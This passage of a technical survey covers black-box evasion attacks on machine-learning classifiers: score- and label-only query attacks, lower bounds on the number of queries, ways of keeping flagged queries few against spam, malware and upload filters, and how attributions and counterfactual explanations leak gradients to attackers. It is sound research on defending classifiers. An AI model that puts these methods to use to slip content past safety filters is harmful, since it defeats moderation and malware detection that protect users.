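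In high dimensions the attacker stops averaging long before the noise cancels. The cosine between the averaged estimate and the true gradient is roughly 1/√(1 + (d − 1)/Q). With 3,072 features it is 0.18 after 100 directions and 0.50 after 1,000. As in a transfer attack, the cosine is the fraction of the white-box effect that the attacker keeps. A blind guess typically has a cosine of 0.018, so 100 directions make the attack about ten times as effective as guessing. The gain over guessing is about √Q when Q is much smaller than d.

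Random directions are no more informative than single features. Measuring 100 of 3,072 equally important features one by one also gives a cosine of 0.18. Directions are useful because the attacker can choose them to suit the data. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to matter in similar ways, so shifting whole patches together needs fewer queries than treating every pixel separately. According to Suya and colleagues, most later work on score-based gradient estimation has tried to find better directions of this kind.

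### Random search

An attacker who can change each feature only up to a fixed limit may not need a gradient. Suppose the limit is 0.3 for each of the filter's three features. The attacker can start by lowering all three by 0.3, which brings the score down to 0.55. Raising the first feature by 0.3 instead gives 1.75, so the attacker undoes that change. Raising the second instead gives −0.05, and the attack succeeds. At each step, the attacker tries a large change, compares two scores and keeps the better input.

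Square Attack, the standard method of this type, does the same with images. It picks a square of pixels at a random position, changes the colours inside it as far as the perturbation budget allows, and keeps the change if the scores move in the attacker's favour. The squares start large and shrink over time. Suya and colleagues rank efficient random search as the best known approach when the service returns all the scores and the attacker has a fixed perturbation budget, particularly an ℓ∞ one. Gradient estimation does better when the aim is to make the change as small as possible.

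Random search also works on decision trees. A small step usually leaves a tree's score unchanged, so the finite-difference estimate is zero. Random search can take larger steps that cross several thresholds at once, and the attacker only has to see whether the score went up or down. A tree model's lack of gradients therefore gives little protection if the service returns scores.

### Finding and following the boundary with labels

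If the service returns only "flagged" or "passed", small steps from x are useless even on a smooth model, because the label stays the same. Small steps are informative only at the decision boundary, where they change the label, so the attacker has to find the boundary first.

In the filter, lowering the first feature by 1 gets the input past. The boundary lies between no change and −1, so the attacker tries the midpoint, then repeats this on whichever half still contains the boundary. Ten halvings locate the crossing at −0.5 to within 0.001. The same search finds crossings at +1 for the second feature and −2 for the third. Each search takes about a dozen queries, including one or two to find an input that passes. Dividing the starting score by these distances would give the weights with their signs reversed, but an attacker who sees only labels does not know the starting score. They therefore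 learn the weights only up to a common factor, which is enough to find the direction.

The total is about 36 queries, compared with four using scores. With 3,072 features, it would be about 37,000, so practical attacks search along a few directions and then improve on them.

**Boundary Attack** (Brendel and colleagues, 2017) was the first widely used method for images. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, which can be very different from the original, and takes random steps along the decision boundary. Each step also moves slightly towards the original, and the attacker keeps it only if the model still gets the answer wrong.

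**The OPT attack** replaces the random walk with an optimisation problem. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) defines g(θ) as the distance from the original input to the decision boundary in direction θ. The label changes abruptly at the boundary, but g usually varies smoothly with θ, and the attacker can measure it by bisection. The attacker can then use random directions to estimate how g changes, just as with scores, and turn θ towards shorter distances. The attack also works on models that have no gradient, and it found adversarial examples with imperceptible changes for a boosted-tree classifier within 30,000 queries. Its weakness is that every measurement of g needs a whole bisection, which takes several queries.

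**Sign-OPT** (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reduces that measurement to one query, because the attacker only needs to know whether the distance gets shorter, not by how much. In the filter, the attacker knows that the boundary is 0.5 away if they lower the first feature. To test whether slightly raising the second feature as well helps, they go the same distance in the direction (−1, 0.1, 0). The score there is −0.04, so the input passes, and the boundary in this direction must be closer than 0.5. In the direction (−1, −0.1, 0), the score at that distance is 0.05, so the filter flags the input and this direction is worse. Sign-OPT runs 200 such tests with random tilts, adds up the tilts with a plus or minus sign depending on each result, and uses the sum to turn θ.

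**HopSkipJump** (Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses labels in a similar way but works from a point on the boundary:

1. Bisect between the original and some misclassified input until the point lies on the boundary.
2. Take small steps from there in random directions. Count a direction as +1 if the model still errs and −1 if it does not, and average the directions with these signs. The result points roughly straight across the boundary.
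3. Move in that direction, then bisect back towards the original, and repeat.

Labels reveal less than scores. From the boundary point (0.5, 0.5, 1), the filter flags a small step in each of the four directions in the table above, because the large first weight dominates the sum. Averaging the four directions gives (−1, 0, 0), which has the right sign for the first feature but shows nothing about the other two. The scores for the same directions revealed all the weights.

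With many features, normally distributed random steps and a nearly flat boundary, an attacker whose input lies exactly on the boundary needs only π/2, or about 1.6, times as many directions with labels as with scores to get the same cosine. Most of the extra queries needed with labels must therefore come from having to start at a distant, misclassified input, work back towards the original and find the boundary again after every move.

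In 2019, Cheng and colleagues compared three of these attacks against an undefended ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet photographs. An attack succeeded if it caused any wrong label with an ℓ2 change of at most 3.0.

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 30,000 queries | 160,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0% | 17% | 42% |
| OPT | 2% | 14% | 34% |
| Sign-OPT | 8% | 50% | 90% |

A standard white-box attack reached 80 per cent, so with enough queries, labels alone were enough to match or beat it. A better white-box attack would presumably have done at least as well as Sign-OPT. On smaller images, HopSkipJump needed about as many queries as Sign-OPT. It made faster progress at first, but Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a smaller change to the image.

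### Whether scores are worth having

In practice, scores have helped attackers much more than labels alone, although in theory the difference at the decision boundary is small. Suya and colleagues put the success rate of the best label-only attack at 20 per cent with 10,000 queries, whereas attacks that see every class's score almost always succeed with the same number.

The attack that Suya and colleagues adapted to use only the top label's confidence mostly lost to SignFlip, a label-only attack. It had up to 100,000 queries per image, so a lack of queries doesn't explain the result. The goal was to make the model choose a particular wrong class. When a service returns only the top score, the attacker can't see that class's score until the class ranks first, so they can't start at the original image and watch the score climb. They have to start with an image of the wanted class and stay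 inside that class's region, as a label-only attacker does. SignFlip does this without using the confidence values.

Returning the top score may not be harmless, because Suya and colleagues think a better attack should be able to use it. An attacker who wants any wrong class can also see the relevant score from the start, since it is the confidence in the correct label, which the attacker wants to lower.

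### How few queries could be enough

The papers on OPT and Sign-OPT prove that their attacks converge, with upper bounds that grow with the number of features, d. For OPT, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy is at most proportional to d. These bounds show how many queries are enough for each method, but not whether a better attack could succeed with far fewer.

A counting argument gives a lower bound on the number of queries that any label-only attack needs against a simple family of linear filters. The filters have d features, the same starting score and weights of the same known size, so the attacker lacks only the signs of the weights. There are 2ᵈ such filters. After n queries, the attacker has seen one of at most 2ⁿ sequences of labels, so any fixed strategy can end in at most 2ⁿ different inputs. If the ℓ∞ budget is the smallest that can work, the attacker has to get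 every sign right, so each input evades only one filter. The attacker therefore needs at least d − 1 queries to evade even half of the filters.

A larger budget makes the task easier because the attacker can get some signs wrong. With r times the smallest workable budget, it is enough to get a share (1 + 1/r)/2 of the signs right. Each final input then beats many filters, and counting them gives

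n ≥ d · (1 − H(p)) − 1,

where p = (1 − 1/r)/2 is the share of signs that may be wrong and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For 3,072 features the minimum is as follows.

| Budget, as a multiple of the smallest that works | Signs that must be right | Label queries needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3,071 |
| 2 | 75% | 579 |
| 5 | 60% | 89 |
| 10 | 55% | 22 |

If the service returns a b-bit score instead of a label, each response has 2ᵇ possible values, so the minimum number of queries falls by a factor of at most b.

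Real attackers may need more queries than these figures, since the bound does not provide a method for reaching them, or fewer if they have prior knowledge. An attacker who knows that a certain word is typical of spam already has one of the signs, and a good substitute model supplies most of them. The table suggests why the number of features alone is a poor guide to how many queries an attack needs. Undefended image classifiers often err after a change far smaller than the limit researchers set, which corresponds to the lower rows. This fits with Suya and colleagues' remark that score-based attacks find many untargeted examples in fewer than 100 queries. Adversarial training increases the smallest change that works, so a higher row applies, or no row does if there is no adversarial example within the limit.

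### What label-only attacks cost now

Recent work focuses on attacks that use few queries. Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, consider a few hundred to a few thousand queries realistic for services that charge per query. They point out that boundary-following attacks waste queries early on, when the current image is still far from the original and small local steps achieve little.

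Their attack, TEA, therefore ignores the boundary at first. It starts with a photograph of the target class and blends it towards the original everywhere except along the edges of the shapes in it, on the theory that these edges preserve the classifier's label. It then repeats this on small patches. TEA needed 251 queries on average to cut the distance between the two photographs by 60 per cent, while the next fastest attack needed 845.

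Even after a 60 per cent cut, the change is far from invisible. After 1,000 queries against a ResNet-50, the median ℓ2 distance was 41, equivalent to shifting every colour value by about 27/255. At 5,000 queries it was 18, or about 12/255, and an older attack had caught up by then. A boundary-following attack had replaced TEA from about 600 queries onwards. The method saves effort mainly for attackers who can tolerate a visible change.

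*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the stricter test of a fixed budget. Its attack considers only directions in which every colour value moves by the same amount, up or down. To find a direction that leads to the target class, it compares a photograph of that class with the original and records whether each colour value is higher or lower. It tests this direction with one query. If the model returns a different label, the attack rotates, crops or recolours the photograph and tries again. Once a direction works, the attack reverses the direction's signs in large blocks of pixels, then in smaller ones, and keeps the changes that bring the boundary closer.

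On ImageNet, directions derived from a starting photograph of the wanted class reached that class at some distance in 10 per cent of cases, compared with 0.5 per cent for photographs of other classes. The table gives GuidedRay's success rates on 1,000 images per row. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small images with 10 and 100 classes.

| Images and goal | ℓ∞ budget | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
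|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, chosen class | 0.03 | 31% | 81% |
| CIFAR-100, chosen class | 0.03 | 5% | 30% |
| ImageNet, chosen class | 0.2 | 25% | 40% |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | 0.03 | 68% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, chosen class, adversarially trained target | 0.03 | 3% | 6% |

The ImageNet results for a target class look respectable only because the perturbation budget of 0.2 (51/255) is more than twelve times what RobustBench allows. Using 30 photographs of the target class instead of one raises the success rate at 5,000 queries from 40 to 77 per cent, so data can substitute for queries here.

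An attacker who sees only labels and has 5,000 queries can easily make an ordinary ImageNet model misclassify an image, if any wrong class will do. GuidedRay does no better at this than RayS, the older attack it builds on, but HopSkipJump succeeded only 19 per cent of the time under the same conditions. Against the adversarially trained model, GuidedRay succeeded 6 per cent of the time, which is still too low for most purposes, and the other attacks that Yuan and colleagues tried stayed below 2 per cent. Some of those images may have no adversarial example within the allowed perturbation, in which case more queries would not help.

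Average query counts need to be read together with success rates. On CIFAR-100, GuidedRay and RayS both averaged just under 2,300 queries in attacks aimed at a chosen class, but these averages cover only successful attacks, and GuidedRay succeeded ten times as often as RayS.

### Combining queries with a substitute

An attacker who has a substitute model and can query the target benefits from using both. The simplest combination is to make an adversarial example on the substitute, send it to the target, and start a query attack only if it fails. When Suya and colleagues tried this with four substitutes and Square Attack, the mean number of queries fell from 2,317 to 117, and every attack succeeded. A published method that uses the same four substitutes to choose promising directions needed 1,242 queries and failed on 2 per cent of images.

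Probably few attacks took close to the mean of 117 queries. If the images whose adversarial examples did not transfer needed the usual 2,317 queries each, then about 95 per cent of attacks succeeded with the first query. The substitutes would then have removed the need for a search in most cases without shortening the remaining searches. They would not reduce the number of queries against a target to which the examples do not transfer, such as a robustly trained model.

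Substitutes can also guide the search. The error of a gradient estimate grows with the number of dimensions the attacker searches, and the gradients of four substitutes span only four dimensions. Suppose the best mixture of these gradients has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the target's gradient. An attacker who sees scores can find that mixture by measuring four slopes, but would need to measure about 300 along random directions to do as well on a 3,072-feature image. An explanation that reveals part of the target's gradient could guide the search in the same way (see the next section).

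*Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) describes an attack that needs only labels. It follows a substitute model's gradients while they make progress, then switches to HopSkipJump's gradient estimate. Park and colleagues report success rates about five times those of earlier label-only attacks at 100 and 250 queries, which are too few to estimate gradients well from scratch. The substitute doesn't have to be specific to the task. Xu and colleagues use only the public CLIP model for their transfer attack, and report that combining it with existing query attacks cuts the number of queries by nearly 80 per cent.

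### When some queries cost more than others

In all these figures, every query counts the same. That is roughly right for an image service that charges per query, where the attacker can multiply the number of queries by the price. Suya and colleagues add that the attacker's own computing time also matters, and that attacks can rank differently when compared by running time instead of number of queries.

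Spam filters, malware detectors and systems that screen uploads for banned images are built to catch bad inputs. A flagged query may get the attacker's account suspended or send the input to a human reviewer, while a query that passes has almost no consequences for the attacker. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr made this argument in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) and found that existing label-only attacks send large numbers of flagged queries. Their own variants of these attacks sent fewer flagged queries, but often needed many more queries in total.

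The title refers to an old puzzle: find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, when you have only a few eggs to break. Bisection is a bad strategy for someone short of eggs. To locate the filter's boundary to within 0.001 on a line of length 1, the attacker has these options, among others:

| Strategy, starting from the side that passes | Queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| halve the interval each time | 10 | about 5 |
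| advance in steps of about 0.03, then search the last step in steps of 0.001 | up to about 60 | 2 |
| advance in steps of 0.001 | up to about 1,000 | 1 |

The direction tests are harder to cut down on. HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT get the most information from a test when its two answers are equally likely, so about half of their tests get flagged. Sign-OPT's 200 tests would produce around 100 flagged queries each time it changes direction. An attacker whose account closes after ten flagged queries could not finish the first change. They would need many accounts, or a substitute model good enough to make most of the tests unnecessary. Providers can also look for the long runs of nearly identical inputs these attacks produce, even when the inputs aren't flagged. A later section covers that defence.

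Scores can also reduce the number of flagged queries. An attacker who starts at the flagged input x and gradually lowers its score gets flagged at nearly every query until the last. On the three-feature filter, the attacker can instead measure the weights using inputs that pass. The input (0, 0, 0) has a score of −1 and passes, and the three inputs that each raise one feature by 0.1 also pass. Those four queries reveal every weight, so the first suspicious input the attacker submits can be the finished adversarial example. A deep network's gradient varies from input to input, so measurements made among harmless inputs are less informative about the gradient near a malicious one, and the attacker has to risk more flagged queries.

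## Feature attributions as a source of gradient information

An attacker who sees scores needs four queries to measure the weights of the three-feature filter, and one who sees only labels needs about 36 to learn their proportions. If the service explains its decisions with input gradients, one query returns all three weights, (2, −1, 0.5). On a deep network, the attacker saves queries at every step, so four steps of projected gradient descent on a 3,072-feature image take four queries instead of 12,292.

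Most explanation methods return something other than the raw gradient. How much of the gradient an attacker can get back depends on the method.

### What each attribution reveals about the filter

The table shows four attributions for x = (1, 0.5, 1). SHAP compares an input with the average input, here (0.5, 0, 1.5). For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), where mᵢ is the feature's average.

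| Attribution | Response | What the attacker still needs to find w |
|---|---|---|
| input gradient | (2, −1, 0.5) | nothing |
| absolute value of the gradient | (2, 1, 0.5) | the signs |
| integrated gradients from (0, 0, 0) | (2, −0.5, 0.5) | nothing (divide by x) |
| SHAP | (1, −0.5, −0.25) | the averages, or a second query |

An attacker who knows the averages can get the gradient by dividing each SHAP value by xᵢ − mᵢ. An attacker who doesn't can query a second point, (2, 1.5, 2), which raises every feature by 1. The SHAP values there are (3, −1.5, 0.25), and subtracting the first point's SHAP values from them gives the gradient, (2, −1, 0.5).

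The sign of a SHAP value is easy to misread. The third feature has a positive weight, so raising it would raise the score, but its SHAP value is −0.25 because the feature is below its average in this input. The attacker should therefore lower the feature further.

SHAP values also add up to the difference between the input's score and the average score. In the filter they add up to 0.25, the difference between 1 and 0.75. A service that returns only a label but attaches SHAP values of its internal score therefore reveals that score up to a constant. The attacker can track the sum across queries and use the score-based methods of the previous section.

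Absolute values, which many saliency maps show because they look cleaner, reveal less because they omit the gradient's signs. With three features, an attacker who sees exact scores can find the signs in one query. Suppose the map shows that raising the features by 0.05, 0.2 and 0.8 shifts the score by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, each up or down. If the score rises by 0.3 when all three are raised together, the signs must be +, −, +. But learning 3,072 signs takes 3,072 bits of information, so an attacker who sees 16-bit scores needs at least 192 queries.

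Sizes without signs are more useful to an attacker when they are more unequal. The linear filters in the previous section's counting argument all had weights of the same known size, so an absolute-value map would look the same for every filter and save no queries. But if 100 of 3,072 features carry half of the squared weight, the attacker can use the map to choose which 100 to measure. Measuring them one by one gives a cosine of 0.71 with the true gradient, compared with 0.18 for 100 random directions.

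### Three ways to put an attribution into a query attack

Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) test these possibilities most systematically in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*. They start from the usual gradient estimate along random directions u and add an attribution e in three ways.

In the simplest attack, the attribution tilts the search. The attacker scales e to length 1 and replaces each random direction by

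√λ · u + √(1 − λ) · e,

where λ, between 0 and 1, expresses how little the attacker trusts the attribution. At λ = 1 this is the ordinary attack, and at λ = 0 every query tests the attribution's own direction. The method suits signed attributions that resemble the gradient.

If the service returns only absolute values, tilting towards them would point the search the wrong way for every feature whose sign is negative. The attacker instead uses the map to scale the random changes:

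√λ · u + √(1 − λ) · |e| ⊙ u,

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Features with high attributions then get larger random changes. Quan and colleagues prove that, among searches that vary each feature independently, this scaling comes closest to a search that knows the signed attribution.

Their remaining attack is for signed attributions that look quite unlike the gradient. The attacker fine-tunes a substitute model with two penalties, one for disagreeing with the target's label and one for producing a different attribution, and then uses the substitute to guide the attack. This requires the attacker to know which explanation method the service uses. It also requires a method that the attacker can differentiate, which rules out LIME. (A later section covers gradient explanations as a means of copying a model for its own sake.)

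### Checking the variance formula

Quan and colleagues explain the benefit of tilting as a trade of variance for bias. Let g be the true gradient, d the number of features, Q the number of directions and θ the angle between e and g. Their formulas are

- variance = [λ²(d + 1)‖g‖² + 4λ(1 − λ)(g·e)²] / Q
- bias = (1 − λ)²‖g‖²(1 − cos²θ)

The squared length of the bias is the part of the error that remains no matter how many queries the attacker sends. The bias is zero if the attribution points exactly along the gradient.

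The bias formula is correct, but the variance formula leaves out a large term. Each tilted direction has a steady slope, which comes from the attribution, as well as a random one. The estimate multiplies the total slope by the whole direction, including its random part, so the steady slope spreads noise over all d features. With this noise included, the variance is

[λ²(d + 1)‖g‖² + λ(1 − λ)(‖g‖² + (d + 2)(g·e)²)] / Q.

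The difference is substantial. For 3,072 features, the table gives the variance with a perfectly aligned attribution as a share of the variance with no attribution.

| λ | Published formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% |

In the corrected version, the variance is almost exactly proportional to λ. To get an equally good estimate, the attacker needs λ times as many directions, so a tenfold saving requires λ = 0.1. Quan and colleagues used λ = 0.9 in all their experiments and found a tenfold saving, which neither formula explains.

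The likely reason is scale. The derivation gives each entry of u a variance of 1, so a random vector with 3,072 entries has a length of about 55, and adding an attribution of length 1 barely changes its direction. The paper leaves this variance as a free parameter and sets it to 1 only for the derivation. If the random vectors in the experiments were about as long as the attribution, then at λ = 0.9 a single tilted direction would have a cosine of about 0.32 with a gradient aligned with the attribution, and matching that would take about 340 random directions. The estimate would then consist mostly of the attribution.

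This is an inference, but the results support it. With two of the attributions, the attack stopped improving after 1,000 queries, and Quan and colleagues blame bias. By their formula, the bias at λ = 0.9 is at most 1 per cent of ‖g‖², which is far too small to stall an attack. The bias would be large enough if the random vectors were short.

### The tenfold saving

The target in these experiments was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In the test with scores, the attacker could cause any misclassification, using an ℓ2 change of up to 1.25. In the test with labels only, the attacker had to produce a particular class and get within an ℓ2 distance of 12.5 from the original image, equivalent to shifting every colour value by about 8/255. SmoothGrad, which appears in the table, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input.

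| Explanation and its use | Scores, 1,000 queries | Scores, 8,000 | Labels, 1,000 | Labels, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7% | 20% | 2% | 19% |
| gradient, to tilt the search | 77% | 83% | 61% | 100% |
| gradient without signs, to scale the search | 10% | 47% | 2% | 56% |
| SmoothGrad, to tilt the search | 27% | 27% | 69% | 98% |
| SmoothGrad, to train a substitute | 60% | 67% | 5% | 54% |
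| integrated gradients, to tilt the search | 23% | 23% | 24% | 76% |
| integrated gradients, to train a substitute | 12% | 53% | 3% | 34% |

An attacker with gradient explanations did far better after 1,000 queries than one without them did after 8,000, whether or not the service returned scores. Quan and colleagues also claim that attacks using SmoothGrad or integrated gradients with scores need less than a tenth as many queries, but this holds only at low success rates. Both attacks stop improving once they succeed on about a quarter of the images, and the attack without explanations had nearly caught up by 8,000 queries.

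Quan and colleagues report using 100 correctly classified images, but their results for the test with scores may rest on only 30, because most of those percentages are multiples of a thirtieth. The gap between 7 and 77 per cent is too large for the small sample to matter, but some of the smaller differences may be noise.

"Tenfold" also understates how much the raw gradient helps, because the experiment measures its benefit to an attack designed for people without gradient access. An attacker who receives the exact gradient doesn't need to estimate it and could run projected gradient descent with one query per step. On an undefended network, that should take tens of queries, not 1,000.

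Using explanations to tilt the search comes close to isolating the marginal leakage that Oksuz and colleagues define, because the attack without explanations estimates the gradient in the same way. Using them to train a substitute does not isolate it, because the attacker without explanations had no substitute, so the comparison also includes the effect of having one. Quan and colleagues also gave the gradient to a 2019 attack that can use a prior guess about the gradient. It succeeded on 50 per cent of images after 1,000 queries, compared with 77 per cent for their own attack. The 27-point gap comes from the attack method, because both attackers had the same explanation.

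### Coarse and unfaithful attributions

Grad-CAM produces a coarse heat map of the regions that mattered, and guided backpropagation drops negative contributions on the way back through the network to get a cleaner picture. Both made the tilted search worse than using no explanation, but with a substitute model they reduced the number of score queries by a factor of two or three. LIME helped only a little.

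The cosine between the attribution and the gradient explains most of this. Each cosine has an equivalent in score queries:

| Cosine with the gradient | Random directions that do as well, with 3,072 features |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31 |
| 0.3 | 304 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 |
| 0.7 | 2,951 |

A coarse map cannot have a high cosine with the gradient unless the gradient is also coarse. Suppose a map gives one signed weight to each of 49 regions, while the gradient's signs vary at random from pixel to pixel. Even the best such map typically has a cosine of only 0.13, which makes it about as useful as 50 random directions. The attacker could measure the 49 regions directly with about 50 score queries. Real gradients are less random, so a real map is somewhat more useful, but heat maps like Grad-CAM's usually also omit the signs.

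A misleading attribution need not hurt a careful attacker who can see scores. The attacker can take a small step in the direction it suggests and check whether the score falls. If it doesn't, they have lost one query and can go back to random directions. Some explanations made the attack worse, but that attack followed them without checking, so an operator cannot count on this effect as protection.

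An attacker does not always do best with the exact gradient at one point. In the test with labels, SmoothGrad did slightly better than the exact gradient at 1,000 queries, although it did much worse in the test with scores. This may be because the allowed change was ten times as large with labels, and SmoothGrad's average of gradients over a neighbourhood is a better guide over that distance. But the two tests also had different goals, so the cause is uncertain.

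### Swapping and correcting features

Some attacks use an attribution only to decide which features to change. Vu, Lai and Nguyen (2024), in *XSUB*, keep the number of queries constant, however many features the input has. The attack has three steps:

1. Pick another class at random, ask for SHAP explanations of several images of that class, and keep the image with the highest single attribution.
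2. Ask for the explanation of the image to disguise, and find its K most important pixels.
3. Replace them, in order of importance, with the K most important pixels of the image from step 1.

The attacker can do the first step in advance and reuse the result. The factors α and β control how strongly the attack removes the old pixels and adds the new ones. At α = β = 1, the attack is a plain swap.

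Vu and colleagues report that changing one pixel fooled a small CIFAR-10 network in up to 80 per cent of cases at α = 100, where the attack subtracts 100 times the pixel's value. The paper describes no step that brings the result back into the valid range for an image file. At α = 1, the success rate for one pixel was only 10 per cent. Replacing 90 of the 1,024 pixels raised the success rate to 96 per cent (with β = 3), but the changes were already visible at 30 pixels.

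The paper has no control in which the attacker changes the same number of randomly chosen pixels. A pixel a hundred times out of range might cause a misclassification wherever it is in the image, so the 80 per cent figure is weak evidence of the explanation's value.

*EG-Booster* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) uses SHAP attributions to improve the output of an existing attack. A positive attribution means that a feature supports the correct class. The method first undoes the changes to features with negative attributions, as long as the input still evades the model. If the original attack failed, it then changes features with positive attributions until the model misclassifies the input or the budget runs out.

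The three-feature filter shows a limit of this rule. Only its first feature has a positive SHAP value, so the attacker changes only that one. This raises the ℓ∞ change needed from 0.29 to 0.5, because changing the other two features would also have helped.

One advantage of the rule is that it uses only the signs of the attributions. SHAP's ranking of the ten most important features varied from run to run, but the outcome of the attack was almost perfectly stable across ten runs, so small errors in the sizes of the attributions did not matter to this attacker.

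On CIFAR-10, the correction raised HopSkipJump's success rate from 14 to 29 per cent. It raised another query-based attack's success rate from 11 to 23 per cent against an adversarially trained network. However, the method checks the label up to about once per feature, and the evaluation gives no query counts. HopSkipJump would also have improved with a few thousand more queries. Its success rate of 14 per cent without the correction was suspiciously low, since a single gradient step with the same perturbation budget of 0.3 fooled the same network 83 per cent of the time.

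In the white-box tests on handwritten digits, the correction raised the success rate of the fast gradient sign method from 28 to 90 per cent. A white-box attacker can compute any explanation without help, so the whole gain came from searching longer and more cleverly than a one-step attack does, rather than from anything the explanations leaked. The gains in the black-box tests may also come from better search.

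The experiments in both papers used DeepExplainer, a version of SHAP that passes contributions back through the network's layers. An outside attacker would have to receive its output from the service or run it on a substitute model. Both papers treat SHAP as needing no access to the target model, which is true of versions that only send queries but not of DeepExplainer.

### Malware and other security classifiers

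Attributions can also show an attacker which changes are unnecessary. This is useful when each change carries a risk, for example when it might break a piece of malware. In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021), Amich and Eshete ran existing attacks on malware and image classifiers, then examined the successful adversarial examples with explanation methods. On average, 36 per cent of the feature changes for each model had worked against the attack by pushing the prediction towards the correct class.

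An attacker with explanations could leave those changes out. However, the experiments altered lists of features, not working programs. A real attacker would also have to build a file that has the desired features and still runs. This may be the harder part, and Amich and Eshete put it outside their scope.

The choice of explanation method matters more for malware than for images, because malware attackers often can only add features, as with the PDF keywords that Biggio and colleagues studied. The version of LIME that Amich and Eshete describe sets some of the input's features to zero and measures how the output changes. An absent keyword is already zero, so the explanation of a malicious file doesn't show the attacker which harmless keywords to add. SHAP has the same limitation if it compares the file with an empty one, but not if it compares it with an average file. An input gradient also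 covers absent keywords.

The attacker can get around the blind spot by requesting an explanation for a harmless file. The explanation shows which of the file's features keep the score low, and the attacker copies those features into the malicious file, much as XSUB copies pixels from an image of another class.

Attributions can also help an attacker against decision trees, which have no useful gradients. LIME and SHAP can still rank the features of an input to a tree because they make larger changes to the input. Amich and Eshete recommend LIME for malware detectors because independent evaluations found it more accurate and stable there than other methods.

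### Which attackers gain

An attacker who sees scores can compute LIME or a query-based version of SHAP themselves, by running the same procedure as the service's explainer. Fitting an explanation with m weights takes at least m + 1 scores. A service that returns such an explanation therefore saves the attacker queries but does not make a new kind of attack possible. If the service withholds it, the attacker needs about 50 more queries for an explanation that covers 49 image regions, or about 3,000 more for one that covers every feature of a small image.

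The apparent saving depends on what counts as a query. Oksuz and colleagues note that one request for LIME or SHAP may trigger many evaluations of the model on the server, and they ask researchers to state which number they report. Both numbers matter for evasion. An attacker who pays per request gets all the internal evaluations for the price of one. The attacker may also escape notice, because the service generates the variations and the attacker submits only one flagged input instead of many. This matters when the service closes an account after ten flagged inputs.

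Attributions help an attacker most when the service otherwise returns only labels. Near the original input, small changes all get the same label, so the attacker can't fit a linear model to the responses. An attribution computed from the internal score provides the missing information about how that score changes. In Quan and colleagues' experiments, having the gradient multiplied the success rate at 1,000 queries by about 11 when the attacker had scores and by about 36 when they had only labels.

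The same distinction affects whether the 2022 study's reduction in queries would hold up against today's attacks. The strongest attacks it used for comparison date from 2019 and 2020. With access to scores, the attack without explanations reached a success rate of only 20 per cent after 8,000 queries. Suya and colleagues' score-based attack, starting from four substitute models, needed only 117 queries on average. The budgets differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but an attacker with substitutes this good could avoid few further queries by using explanations.

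Explanations seem to give a more durable advantage over attacks that see only labels. Swaminathan and Akgün's TEA, a label-only attack from 2025, also aims for a chosen class on a ResNet-50. After 1,000 queries, its images were still at a median distance of 41 from the originals. With gradient explanations, Quan and colleagues' attack had brought 61 per cent of images to within 12.5 after the same number of queries. The gap is wide, although the two attacks were tested on different photographs.

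A gradient explanation would probably help an attacker most against robustly trained models. In Djilani and colleagues' tests, transfer attacks almost always failed against such models while white-box attacks often succeeded, and much of that difference comes from having the target's own gradient. A service that defends its model this way and then returns input gradients would give attackers the gradient information that substitute models failed to provide.

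## Counterfactual explanations as points across the boundary

A counterfactual explanation gives an attacker an input that is already across the decision boundary, whereas a feature attribution gives only a direction and leaves the attacker to work out how far to go. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations so that people could learn what would have changed an automated decision without having to understand the model. They also pointed out that the literature on adversarial examples already contained algorithms for finding these inputs.

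### The same objective for both

The method of Wachter and colleagues looks for the input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the output the person wants and d measures the distance from the original input x. The factor λ sets how much a miss counts compared with distance. The program solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. Carlini and Wagner's attack, a standard white-box method, minimises

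c · ℓ(x′) + d(x, x′),

where c plays the part of λ and the loss ℓ reaches zero once the model gives the class the attacker wants.

On the three-feature filter, with a target score of 0 and squared ℓ2 distance, the search returns an x′ with a score of 1/(1 + 5.25λ), which is 0.16 for λ = 1 and 0.002 for λ = 100. As λ increases, x′ approaches the boundary point (0.62, 0.69, 0.90) from the flagged side but never reaches it, so the service has to set the target score slightly past the boundary to return an input that passes.

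In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) show that for linear scores this method can give the same answer as Carlini and Wagner's attack and as DeepFool, which repeatedly steps to the nearest boundary of a linear approximation. They also compared the methods on neural networks trained on bail defendants' records and census income data. The rank correlation between the counterfactual change and the adversarial change was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means both methods rank the features identically. The correlation was only between 0.63 and 0.70 for a counterfactual method that stays close to realistic data.

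For a fair comparison, the researchers let the counterfactual methods change every feature, including age, race and gender. A service advising real people would hold these three fixed, so its counterfactuals could differ more from adversarial examples than these figures suggest.

### What an attacker learns from one response

The difference between x and the closest ℓ2 counterfactual is (0.38, −0.19, 0.10), which is w divided by 5.25. One response therefore gives the attacker a point on the boundary and the direction of w, which together determine the label of every input. Finding these from labels alone took about 36 queries.

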